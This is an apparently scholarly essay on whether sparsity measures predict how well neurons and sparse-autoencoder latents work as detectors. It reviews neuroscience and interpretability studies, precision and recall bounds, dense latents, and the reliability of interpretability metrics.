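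In sparse coding, a neuron that responds rarely is also supposed to respond reliably when it does. Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009) tested this in *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex* by briefly showing natural scenes to anaesthetised ferrets. Of 89 neurons, 12 responded to fewer than 5% of the images, but half responded to more than 25%. Differences in how the neurons responded to moving striped patterns accounted for 67% of the variance in sparseness, so most of that variation seems to follow from what each neuron responds to.

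The responses were not very dependable either. The timing of a neuron's first spike (a brief electrical pulse) varied more across repeats of the same image than between different images. This variability also made the neurons look sparser than they were, which should worry anyone who uses sparsity to choose a detector. A unit that should fire on 20% of inputs but randomly misses half of them fires on only 10%, so its errors give it a better sparsity score.

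Willmore, Mazer and Gallant (2011) examined three common assumptions about sparse codes:

- **Codes with high lifetime sparseness need few spikes.** They showed that a code can have high lifetime sparseness however many spikes it uses. Doubling every firing rate, for example, doubles the number of spikes but leaves kurtosis and the Treves–Rolls ratio unchanged.
- **Codes with high lifetime sparseness also have high population sparseness.** They found, as Willmore and Tolhurst had, that the two need not be correlated.
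- **The brain maximises lifetime sparseness.** They measured responses to natural images in three areas of macaque visual cortex, V1, V2 and V4. If each stage of processing made the code sparser, lifetime sparseness should have risen from V1 to V4, but it didn't.

Exponential distributions described the responses in all three areas well. An exponential distribution with mean $\mu$ has a mean square of $2\mu^2$, so its Treves–Rolls ratio is 0.5, in the middle of the scale. Its excess kurtosis is 6, which would count as clearly sparse compared with a normal distribution. Willmore, Mazer and Gallant suggest that the neurons transmit as much information as they can for a limited average firing rate. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* similarly describes lifetime sparseness in V1 as moderate and widely varying between neighbouring cells.

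Berkes and colleagues studied how sparseness changes as an animal learns to see. When they trained a standard sparse coding model on patches of natural images, its lifetime and population sparseness both rose. They then recorded from the visual cortex of 15 ferrets, aged from about 30 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days, while the animals watched scenes from a film. In the ferrets, lifetime, population and activity sparseness all fell with age, with rank correlations of −0.65, −0.75 and −0.79. The neurons' activity also became more interdependent, which Berkes and colleagues think probably explains the fall in population sparseness.

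A second experiment used three adult rats, awake and under four levels of anaesthesia. In the model, units inhibit one another through recurrent connections, and weakening these connections made activity less sparse. Anaesthesia disrupts such connections in the cortex, so it should also have made activity less sparse, but all three sparsity measures rose with the dose. If the same holds for ferrets, the neurons that Tolhurst and colleagues recorded would have looked even less sparse in awake animals. Each electrode in the Berkes experiments picked up several cells, which lowers the absolute scores but matters less for comparisons between ages or doses.

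Zylberberg and DeWeese argue that the falling sparseness in the ferret data doesn't rule out a sparse coding objective. They trained sparse coding models and found that a network that began sparser than its eventual equilibrium became less sparse as it learned. In one of the models, they also trained a network that began denser and became sparser, and both networks ended up about equally sparse, with similar filters. By the same logic, rising sparseness wouldn't prove that a network has a sparse coding objective.

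### What average L0 leaves open

An SAE has an exact link between the two directions, because average L0 over $N$ inputs equals the sum of the firing frequencies of all $K$ latents:

$$\bar{L}_0=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[z_{ij}>0]=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[z_{ij}>0]\right)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z_{ij}>0]$ is 1 if latent $j$ is active on input $i$ and 0 otherwise. Average L0 therefore fixes the average firing frequency, at $\bar{L}_0/K$, and nothing else about the frequencies.

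A published average L0 of 50 could describe either of two different dictionaries of 10,000 latents. In the first, every latent fires on 0.5% of tokens. In the second, 80 latents fire on half of all tokens and the other 9,920 fire on about 0.1% each. Those 80 dense latents contribute 40 to the average L0, so they make up four-fifths of the active latents on a typical token. An operator looking for a rare property might prefer the second dictionary, because most of its latents fire less often than those in the first. But a researcher reading through its active latents token by token would mostly see the same 80.

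In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trained two kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents on Pythia 70M, a small language model. One was a TopK SAE, and the other used their own method, which combines a weighted L1 penalty with a penalty on squared activations. At an L0 of about 128, the average firing frequency was about 3.1% in both. But the most active tenth of latents held 86% of the total activation in the TopK SAE and 48% in the other. The Gini index, which measures how unevenly the latents shared the activity, was 0.903 for the TopK SAE and 0.670 for the other.

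This index compares the total activity of whole columns, so it measures neither lifetime nor population sparseness. The TopK SAE also had more latents that never fired (12% against 3%), but it reconstructed the model's activations better, explaining 90% of their variance against 85%. Chaudhry and colleagues didn't test whether people could interpret the latents, so the comparison doesn't show which dictionary's latents would make better alarms. They attribute the difference to heavier penalties on very active latents, but their formula for the L1 weights gives those latents lighter penalties, so the cause is unclear.

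Firing frequency is also ambiguous, because it depends on what counts as one input. Zylberberg and DeWeese make the same point about neurons, whose lifetime sparseness varies with the time scale of measurement. Suppose a latent has an independent 1% chance of firing on each token, and the operator's alarm goes off if it fires anywhere in a prompt. The alarm would go off on $1-0.99^{200}$, or 87%, of 200-token prompts. In real text, a latent's activations often cluster, which would lower the figure, but a latent that fires on few tokens can still fire in a large share of conversations.

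### Which direction does each method limit?

L0 and firing frequency can vary separately, so it matters which one a training method controls. TopK limits how many latents fire on each input, but the same latent could be among the $k$ on every input. Whether a latent fires also depends on how strongly the others activate, which affects its reliability near the cutoff. BatchTopK limits only the total number of activations in a batch, so there is no fixed limit on how many latents fire on one input or how many inputs one latent fires on.

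JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, or column of the matrix, whereas BatchTopK in effect applies one threshold to the whole dictionary, as *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* points out. But a latent's threshold alone doesn't determine how often it fires, because a latent with a high threshold can still exceed it on half of all tokens. The L0 penalty doesn't determine this either, because it adds the same amount to the loss for every active cell in the matrix. One latent that fires on half the tokens therefore adds as much to the loss as 50 latents that each fire on 1%, and training can keep the dense latent if it reduces reconstruction error enough.

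Other methods limit the columns directly. During training, a winner-take-all autoencoder keeps each unit's largest activations across a batch, up to a set percentage, and sets the rest to zero. A feature-choice SAE limits how many tokens each latent can be active on, rather than how many latents can be active on each token. Sparse filtering, an older feature-learning method, works less directly. It rescales every unit to have the same total squared activity over the data, then encourages concentrated activity on each input. The reasoning is similar to the identity for L0: if every row has $k$ active units and all $K$ units fire equally often, each must fire on a share $k/K$ of inputs.

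| Method | What it controls | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Number of active latents on each input | How often each latent fires |
| BatchTopK | Number of active cells in a batch | L0 on one input and how often each latent fires |
| JumpReLU | A threshold for each latent, plus a penalty on total L0 | L0 on one input and how often each latent fires |
| Winner-take-all autoencoder | Largest share of a batch on which each unit is active | Number of active units on one input |
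| Feature-choice SAE | Number of tokens for each latent | Number of active latents on one token |
| Sparse filtering | Equal squared activity for every unit, with concentrated rows | Exact counts in either direction |

A column limit acts on the same column that the operator reads when monitoring, but no single limit suits every latent because real properties differ greatly in how common they are. A limit that suits requests for malware would be far too low for a latent that tracks whether the text is in English.

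### Are latents that fire often a mistake?

Many SAEs contain latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. An SAE with a low L0 can still contain them, and the texts that activate them often have nothing obvious in common. One view is that these latents are artefacts of training, which a better method should remove. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025), part of the Google DeepMind work by Smith and colleagues, takes this approach by changing the sparsity penalty. A reader commented that the latents might instead be directions in a part of the model that really is active most of the time. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary a worse description of the model.

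Sun and colleagues tested the artefact view on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They took the dense latents (those active on more than 10% of tokens) from an SAE trained on layer 25, erased the subspace these latents span from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents after the dense subspace was erased than it did in the control, whether it had 16,384 or 32,768 latents in total. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents. This is good evidence that dense latents come from something in the model's activations and not just from the training procedure.

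Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE latent can't be negative, so the SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is above zero about half the time and the thresholds are low, each latent in the pair will fire on about half of all tokens. In that case, an accurate representation should produce a high firing frequency.

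Sun and colleagues then looked for functions and identified six classes of dense latents:

- **Position latents** track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- **Context-binding latents** follow the main idea in a stretch of text, but which idea they follow changes from text to text.
- **Nullspace latents** lie in directions with little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Some of them help to control how uncertain the prediction is.
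- **Alphabet latents** raise or lower the chance that the next token starts with a particular letter.
- **Meaningful-word latents** respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
- **Principal-component latents** reconstruct the direction along which the activations vary most.

A latent can have a function and still be hard to monitor, as context-binding latents show. One latent in a pair seemed to track facts about casinos in one text and healthcare in another. To test what these pairs do, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and asked a language model judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs with the strongest effects, the judge found the answer unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These latents appear to influence what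 the model writes, but monitoring requires a signal that means the same thing across conversations.

Nullspace latents, by contrast, are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them. They made up 40% of the dense latents at layer 25. The combined activity of one pair correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's output, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. An operator could find that useful, but an interpretability score based on the activating texts would probably not reflect it.

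Firing frequency can also differ between latents with the same kind of function. Of 114 alphabet latents at layer 25, only 21 were dense. A latent for tokens starting with R fired on 16% of tokens, while one for tokens starting with "br" fired on 0.6%. A 10% cut-off would keep one and discard the other, though the difference may mostly reflect how common the letters are.

The evidence for some of the classes is too weak to fully support their labels. Sun and colleagues counted a latent as tracking position if its rank correlation with position was above 0.4 in either direction, but position can leave much of such a latent's variation unexplained. They also measured activity along the latent's direction without applying its threshold, so the result is more about the direction than about the alarms an operator would get from the latent. The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents,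 and most of the analysis used one SAE per layer of one model.

Sun and colleagues also think some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their erasure experiment can't rule this out, because erasing a subspace also removes any sparse features that overlap with it. Such a mixture would come from the model's activations, as they argue, but would still be a poor detector, as on the artefact view.

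*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract, reports that SAEs trained from different random starts find the same dense subspace but not the same dense latents within it. By the definition of monitorability used here, only the subspace passes the recovery test. An operator who wanted to monitor a signal in that subspace would do better to find a direction that tracks it than to rely on the latents from one training run.

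## What can a sparsity measure say about a detector, in principle?

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 conversations are harmful, and that a unit has the value 1 on those 50 and 0 on the rest. The unit detects harmful conversations with perfect precision and recall. If we shuffle its values at random among the conversations, it still fires 50 times, but on average only 2.5 of those firings are on harmful conversations. Precision and recall both fall from 1 to about 0.05, which is no better than chance. The shuffle doesn't change the unit's firing frequency, kurtosis, Treves–Rolls ratio, Hoyer sparseness or Gini index, because their formulas use only the list of values, not which conversation has which value.

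The same goes for any lifetime measure. There are about $10^{85}$ ways for a unit to fire on 50 of 1,000 conversations. They all get the same scores, but only one picks out the 50 harmful conversations. A lifetime measure alone can't show what a unit detects, or even that it detects anything.

Some label-free scores for monosemanticity have the same limit. *Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "Monosemantic Scale" to find monosemantic neurons during training without a labelled dataset. The score is the squared distance of a neuron's new value from its past mean, divided by its past variance. If the mean and variance come from the whole dataset, the score averages about 1 for every neuron, and the average of its square is the neuron's kurtosis before subtracting 3. A neuron whose value jumps on random inputs can therefore score the same as one whose value jumps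 on French text.

Learning more about a detector requires some knowledge of which features the inputs contain. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) generated the features themselves, so they could switch on one at a time and record each neuron's response. They divided the response to the strongest feature by the sum of the responses to all features, and called a neuron monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999. The ratio is also a sparsity measure, but over features instead of inputs. A score of 1 shows that a neuron responds to only one feature, but not which one. The neuron can still have poor recall, because the test used each feature at full strength, while strengths in the training data ranged from 0 to 1. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which can keep a neuron silent when its feature is weak.

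Biological neurons can be equally sparse and still differ as detectors. DiCarlo and Rust (2012), in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness*, compared macaque neurons in V4 and in inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing. In both areas, the average neuron responded at more than half its peak rate to about 10% of natural images. But the inferotemporal neurons were more selective for particular combinations of visual features and more tolerant of changes in an object's position and size. Within each area, sparseness rose with selectivity and fell with tolerance, so the two differences between the areas offset each other. An alarm needs selectivity to avoid false alarms and tolerance to avoid misses.

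### How firing frequency limits precision and recall

Sparsity does limit how good a detector can be, once the operator knows how common the property is. Let the property occur on a share $q$ of inputs, let the unit fire on a share $p$, and let both happen together on a share $t$. Then precision is $t/p$ and recall is $t/q$. Since $t$ can't be larger than either $p$ or $q$,

$$\text{precision} \le \min\left(1, \frac{q}{p}\right), \qquad \text{recall} \le \min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

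Suppose that one input in 10,000 is a request for help with a bioweapon, and that a latent fires on 1% of inputs. A million inputs then contain 100 such requests and set off 10,000 alarms. Even if the latent catches all 100 requests, 9,900 of the alarms are false, so its precision can't exceed 1%. Its firing frequency is well under the 10% cut-off for dense latents, but is still a hundred times the frequency of the requests. A latent that fires on one input in 100,000 could have perfect precision, but its recall can't exceed 10%.

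A unit can have perfect precision and perfect recall only if $p = q$, so the best firing frequency for an alarm is the frequency of the property. But even a unit with that frequency could have zero precision and zero recall if $p + q$ is at most 1, because it might never fire when the property is present.

The definitions also give a useful identity:

$$p \times \text{precision} = q \times \text{recall}$$

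An operator who knows how often a latent fires ($p$) and how often the property occurs ($q$) can calculate recall from precision. For example, if a latent fires on 1% of inputs with a precision of 0.5, and the property occurs in 2% of inputs, the latent's recall is 0.25. But a sparsity measure can't supply $q$, which somebody has to estimate from labelled data.

### What changes with the threshold

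Firing frequency is how often an alarm goes off if any activity above zero triggers it. At a higher threshold $\tau$, the same bounds apply, with $p$ replaced by the share of inputs on which the unit exceeds $\tau$. Unit B from the earlier example, which has many weak activations and a few strong ones, sets off the alarm on 20% of inputs at a threshold of 0 and on 1% at a threshold of 1. Unit A sets it off on 5% at any threshold from 0 up to 1. The table gives the highest precision and recall that each alarm could have for two properties, one found on 5% of inputs and one on 1%.

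| Alarm | Share of inputs that trigger it | Precision, 5% property | Recall, 5% property | Precision, 1% property | Recall, 1% property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, any activity | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| B, any activity | 20% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| B, above 1 | 1% | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A could perfectly detect the more common property and unit B the rarer one, so no sparsity ranking of the two can be right for both properties. Kurtosis and Hoyer sparseness rank B as sparser because of its strong activations. A higher threshold would isolate those activations, but neither measure gives the operator that threshold.

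The Treves–Rolls ratio sets a lower limit on firing frequency, because it can't be higher than $p$. A non-negative unit with a ratio of 0.3 must fire on at least 30% of inputs, so an alarm triggered by any activity would have poor precision on a rare property. But a low ratio doesn't imply a low firing frequency, as B shows.

Researchers also choose very different thresholds. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a scoring pipeline that counts a latent as active above 1% of its peak activation. DiCarlo and Rust's figure for neurons used half the peak. B's weak activations all count as active at the 1% threshold, but none do at half the peak.

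Weak activations can be hard to classify even when the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. They used F1 to score each latent as a detector of the feature closest to its direction, counting any value above zero as firing. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. When they made the features' strengths more variable, the latents' directions matched the features better, but F1 fell for every kind of SAE. They think F1 fell because weak activations are hard to tell apart from interference between overlapping features.

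### Selectivity measures for single units

Signal detection theory describes a detector by its hit rate $h$, which is another name for recall, and its false alarm rate $f$, the share of inputs without the property that set it off. Precision depends on both of these and on the base rate $q$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{qh}{qh + (1-q)f}$$

When $q$ is small, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than hits. Measures that leave out misses or the base rate can therefore make the same unit look like an excellent detector or a very poor one. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found this in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They ran the network on 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly and compared several measures on thousands of its hidden units.

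Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than three-quarters of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same kind of object. One unit passed this test with monarch butterflies in 59 of its top 60 images. But the dataset contained 1,241 monarchs, so an alarm that went off only for those 60 images would have a recall of 0.05. No unit could have much higher recall with only 60 alarms, because they could catch at most 60 of the 1,241 monarchs.

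With a lower threshold, the other bound limits precision. The unit was active on about 17% of all images, while monarchs appeared in 0.17% of them, so an alarm for any activity could have a precision of at most about 1%. It would still miss the 72 monarchs for which the unit stayed at zero.

Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that maximizes "informedness", the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. The butterfly unit scored 0.82 out of 1, which looks good because informedness ignores the base rate. They report that over 99% of the images above that threshold showed something other than a monarch. Their other figures imply a slightly lower share, at most 98.7%, because the unit's activation was zero on 72 monarch images, which limits the hit rate to 0.94 and the false alarm rate to 0.12. The unit would be a poor alarm by either figure.

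Another measure compares a unit's mean activation $\mu_A$ on one class of images with its mean $\mu_{\neg A}$ on all the others:

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

A unit that fires on one butterfly photograph and nothing else gets the maximum score of 1, although it misses every other butterfly. This makes the measure especially misleading for sparse units. One AlexNet unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, while orangutans were the most common class among its top images. Across the units, the measure had a correlation of only 0.38 with the share of top images from one class, and 0.14 with informedness.

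Despite these results, the units may still detect something. Gale and colleagues suggest that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown visual feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. The unit might detect that feature well, but an operator who wants to find monarchs would still need a different detector.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring how well a description fits a unit. In one test, they randomly removed half of the labels marking where the described concept was present. In another, they added false labels until the number of labels doubled. A good score should fall in both cases. Only five measures passed consistently: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union (the number of inputs where the concept is present and the unit is active, divided by the number where at least one is true)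 and the area under the precision–recall curve. The others failed mainly on units that are rarely active.

Balanced accuracy, which interpretability pipelines often use, was one of the measures that failed. Suppose a latent fires on one input in 1,000, and its explanation fits all of those inputs and an equal number on which the latent is silent. The latent then detects only half of the inputs that the explanation fits, so its recall is 0.5. But the explanation is right on every input where the latent fires and on 99.9% of those where it doesn't, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. Its F1 score is 0.67, which reflects the misses much better.

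### Why are rare features hard to check?

Even a good measure needs enough examples. Gerasimov and colleagues set aside 2 million tokens of text for explaining and scoring latents, and a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would fire about 20 times in that text. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents, lists one latent with a firing frequency of 0.001%. Its dashboard was built from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, which gives roughly 31 firings.

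If the property is equally rare, the same 2 million tokens contain about 20 positive examples for measuring recall. When the true recall is $r$ and there are $n$ independent positives, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{20}} \approx 0.07$$

A latent that catches 18 of the 20 could plausibly have a true recall from about 0.70 to 0.97. Even if it caught all 20, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 0.86. The operator would need 900 positives, which would take about 90 million tokens to find, to reduce the standard error to 0.01. Rare words and topics also tend to cluster in a few documents, which makes the examples less independent and the real uncertainty larger.

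Precision is much easier to check than recall. Someone can estimate precision by reading the 20 passages on which the latent fires, but any misses are scattered among the nearly 2 million tokens on which it does not fire.

Labelling errors make this worse. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found that paid online raters gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even for clear image concepts such as lizards. If 10 images in 10,000 show a lizard, a rater with that error rate would correctly label about 9 of them and wrongly see lizards in about 1,300 others. A majority vote of three independent raters would still leave over 450 false lizard labels.

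They used a cheap image model to guess which images contain the concept, then mostly showed raters images that the model considered likely to contain it and that also strongly activated the neuron. They weighted each answer to correct for how likely the image was to be chosen. This method estimated the correlation between a neuron and a concept about as accurately as random sampling, with about 30 times fewer labels. A better way of combining the raters' answers gave a further fivefold saving, and together the changes cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. But if an image contains the concept and neither the neuron nor the image model responds to it, the image is very unlikely to be chosen, so such misses are still hard to find.

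Automated scores for latents often use even fewer examples. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, scores each explanation on 14 passages: ten random ones, two with the latent's highest activations and two sampled in proportion to activation. A rare latent will be inactive on almost all the random passages, so a judge that always predicted inactivity would score about 0.71 (10/14). Changing one answer moves the score by 0.07. Gerasimov and colleagues list a different mix for the same pipeline, with ten passages sampled by activation and two random ones. A judge that always predicted activity would score at least 0.86 on that mix.

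With so few examples, a latent's score can depend heavily on which ones the pipeline draws. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this on about 250 latents from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. When they redrew the activating examples, the correlation was 0.18 and 0.07 for detection scores in the two models, and slightly below zero for simulation scores. The ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. When they changed only the wording of the explanations, the correlations for detection scores were 0.82 and 0.93.

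The average score over many latents was much more stable, so this noise matters less for comparing whole dictionaries than for choosing one latent to monitor. The noise also weakens any measured correlation between sparsity and interpretability across latents. Under the usual assumption that the noise is unrelated to sparsity, the measured correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability. With a reliability of 0.18, even a perfect correlation would be measured as about 0.42.

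## Within one model, are sparser units easier to interpret?

An operator can compare sparsity within one model in two ways. One is to compare individual units, such as a latent that fires on one image in a hundred and another that fires on one in ten thousand. Studies that do this have found either no relationship between sparsity and interpretability or a small advantage for units that fire more often. The other is to train several SAEs on the same layer, each with a different number of active latents, and compare their dictionaries. These studies have mostly found that sparser codes are easier to interpret, up to a point.

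### Neurons in image models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could interpret 767 units from nine image models. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it most and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. About 30 people judged each unit. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

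The same study tested whether sparser units got higher scores. In a convolutional network, a unit is a channel, which produces a map with one value for each position in the image. The study measured a channel's sparsity in two ways. The first was the share of positions without a positive value, averaged over a large set of photographs, and the second was the share of photographs for which the whole map had no positive value. As with tokens and prompts, a channel can be silent at most positions and still respond somewhere in most images. Both measures were at most weakly related to the scores.

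The evidence is weaker than the total of 767 units implies, because Zimmermann and colleagues analyzed each model separately, with about 84 units in each. With that few units, a correlation must exceed about 0.21 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily miss a modest relationship. The scores are also noisy. If a unit's true score is 80%, a score measured from 30 answers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

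The task also tests only the extremes of a unit's activity. A unit that fires on 1% of images and one that fires on half of them can both get a perfect score if their top and bottom images are easy to tell apart. In two of the models, the researchers made the task harder by choosing less extreme images for the final question. Accuracy fell sharply, even at the 99th percentile of the unit's activity, and units that were easy to interpret at the extremes didn't necessarily stay that way. An alarm also has to work on these less extreme inputs.

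Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection, that people can solve the task by elimination. If the least activating images all show corn and one of the two new images shows corn, a participant can pick the other one without knowing what the unit responds to. To test this, the researchers replaced the nine most activating images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, two of the original models.

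This control gives one baseline per model, so it can't show whether elimination helps more with sparse units or dense ones. If elimination helps more with dense units, it could have hidden an advantage for sparse ones.

### Do frequent latents have more clarity?

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found that latents firing more often tend to be easier to interpret. They trained TopK SAEs with 30,000 latents, 64 active at a time, on CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with text. Their interpretability score, clarity, uses a separate image model to measure how similar a latent's 20 most activating images are. In one version of CLIP, 17,455 latents fired on at least 20 images, enough to be scored, and most scored low.

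The best predictor of clarity was a latent's mean activation on its top 20 images, which had a correlation of 0.75 with clarity. Across four versions of CLIP, firing frequency also correlated positively with clarity, but more weakly, and the relationship was easier to see on a logarithmic scale. Dreyer and colleagues point out that this positive correlation with frequency contradicts the common assumption that sparsity promotes interpretability.

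Almost all of these latents are sparse by ordinary standards, though, so the result is mostly a comparison between rare and very rare latents. With 64 of 30,000 latents active on each image, the average latent fires on 0.2% of images, far below the 10% cut-off for dense latents.

Clarity may also favour frequent latents because of how it picks images. If a latent fires on only 20 images, its score covers all of its activity, including the weakest. If it fires on 2,000, the score covers only the strongest 1%. Suppose that two latents have the same exponential distribution of activations when they fire, with a mean of 1. The expected average of the 20 strongest out of $n$ activations is

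$$1 + \sum_{i=21}^{n}\frac{1}{i} \approx 1 + \ln\frac{n}{20}$$

This is 1 for the latent with 20 firings and about 5.6 for the latent with 2,000. The second latent looks more than five times as strong only because there are more activations to choose from. Since strength and clarity are correlated, it would probably also get a higher clarity score, even if the full set of images that activate it is just as mixed. Drawing 20 images at random from all those that activate each latent would be a fairer comparison.

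There could still be a real difference in quality. A latent in a TopK SAE learns mainly from inputs on which it is active. Training made about three passes through 1.28 million images, so a latent that fires on 20 of them would have been active only about 60 times. Its direction might be poorly learned, and a very low firing frequency would then be a useful warning sign.

### Dictionaries with fewer active latents

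The evidence for sparser codes comes mainly from comparing whole dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP with an average of 1, 10, 20 or 50 active latents per image. They scored each latent by how similar pairs of images are to each other, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the latent strongly.

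Scores were higher overall when fewer latents were allowed to be active, but the SAE also lost more of the model's information. It explained 74.9% of the variance in the activations with 50 active latents, 66.8% with 20 and 31.3% with one.

The score agrees fairly well with human judgement. Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. The majority answer matched the score in 79.0% of 1,000 questions. Agreement ranged from 55.7% when the two scores were less than 0.1 apart to 93.5% when they were 0.8 to 0.9 apart.

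However, a sparser code could raise this score without making its latents better detectors. With one active latent per image, an SAE nearly sorts images into groups, and smaller groups tend to contain more similar images. If it split photographs of parrots into ten groups by pose and background, each latent could score very high and still miss most parrots.

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, found a similar advantage for sparser codes in a language model. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and scored the latents' explanations by detection. For both TopK and BatchTopK, the SAE with an L0 of 32 tended to score higher than the one with an L0 of 128.

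This drop disappeared when they changed the training method. An ordinary TopK SAE with a budget of 128 only has to reconstruct the activations well using all 128 active latents together. Their hierarchical SAE also has to do it with the strongest latent alone, the strongest two, and so on, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{j=1}^{128}\lVert x-\hat{x}_j\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents. The hierarchical SAE scored almost the same at an L0 of 128 as at 32, and it reconstructed the activations at least as well as the SAEs trained separately for each level. So having more active latents doesn't necessarily make them harder to interpret.

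Balagansky and colleagues also compared how often latents fired in SAEs trained with a budget of 128. Latents in the hierarchical SAE tended to fire less often. Both kinds of SAE have the same average firing frequency, about 0.2%, so a minority of latents in the hierarchical SAE must fire more often to make up for the rest. This difference might partly explain the better scores. The hierarchical SAE also had more latents with strong activations, which Balagansky and colleagues consider a possible explanation for the scores.

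The detection test may be harder for denser dictionaries. Raising L0 from 32 to 128 makes the average latent fire four times as often, so a random passage is more likely to contain a weak activation. Explanations tend to leave out weak activations, so the language model judge may not predict that the latent fires on that passage. For an operator, these weak activations would be false alarms unless the threshold were high enough to exclude them.

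Sparser isn't always better, even when comparing dictionaries. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on a model of chest X-rays and measured how each latent's activity correlated with 14 medical labels. They calculated the entropy of these correlations, which is low when a latent is associated mainly with one label. SAEs that combined sparsity with good reconstruction generally had lower entropy, but entropy rose again beyond a certain level of sparsity. They suggest that the sparsest codes could no longer express enough.

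Noise could be another reason for the rise. The SAE they chose had 0.2% of its latents active on each image, and the test set had 200 images per label, or 2,800 in total. An average latent would fire on about six of them, which is very few for estimating 14 correlations. In a sparser SAE, an average latent would fire on even fewer images.

### When interpretability metrics disagree

If two interpretability scores rank the same dictionaries differently, sparsity can't predict both equally well. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several metrics on 27 combinations of three kinds of SAE, three image models and three datasets. The SAEs worked on patches, the small squares into which these models divide an image. Four of the metrics, along with the share of latents active on each patch, are:

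- **Distance from data:** how far the dictionary's directions lie from the nearest real activations.
- **Coherence:** the highest cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary.
- **Monosemanticity:** the score from Pach and colleagues.
- **Automated interpretability:** the simulation test adapted to images, with captions of image patches in place of text.

The results published for the 27 combinations give these Pearson correlations:

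| | Share of latents active | Distance from data | Coherence | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from data | 0.79 | | | |
| Coherence | −0.91 | −0.86 | | |
| Monosemanticity | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.45 | |
| Automated interpretability | −0.18 | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.33 |

Chiaburu and colleagues count a correlation as strong if it is above 0.6 or below -0.6. Only the three correlations among active share, distance from data and coherence are that strong, and none of these measures tests interpretability directly. The two scores that do, monosemanticity and automated interpretability, have a weak negative correlation. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single metric of this kind is enough to verify that latents are interpretable.

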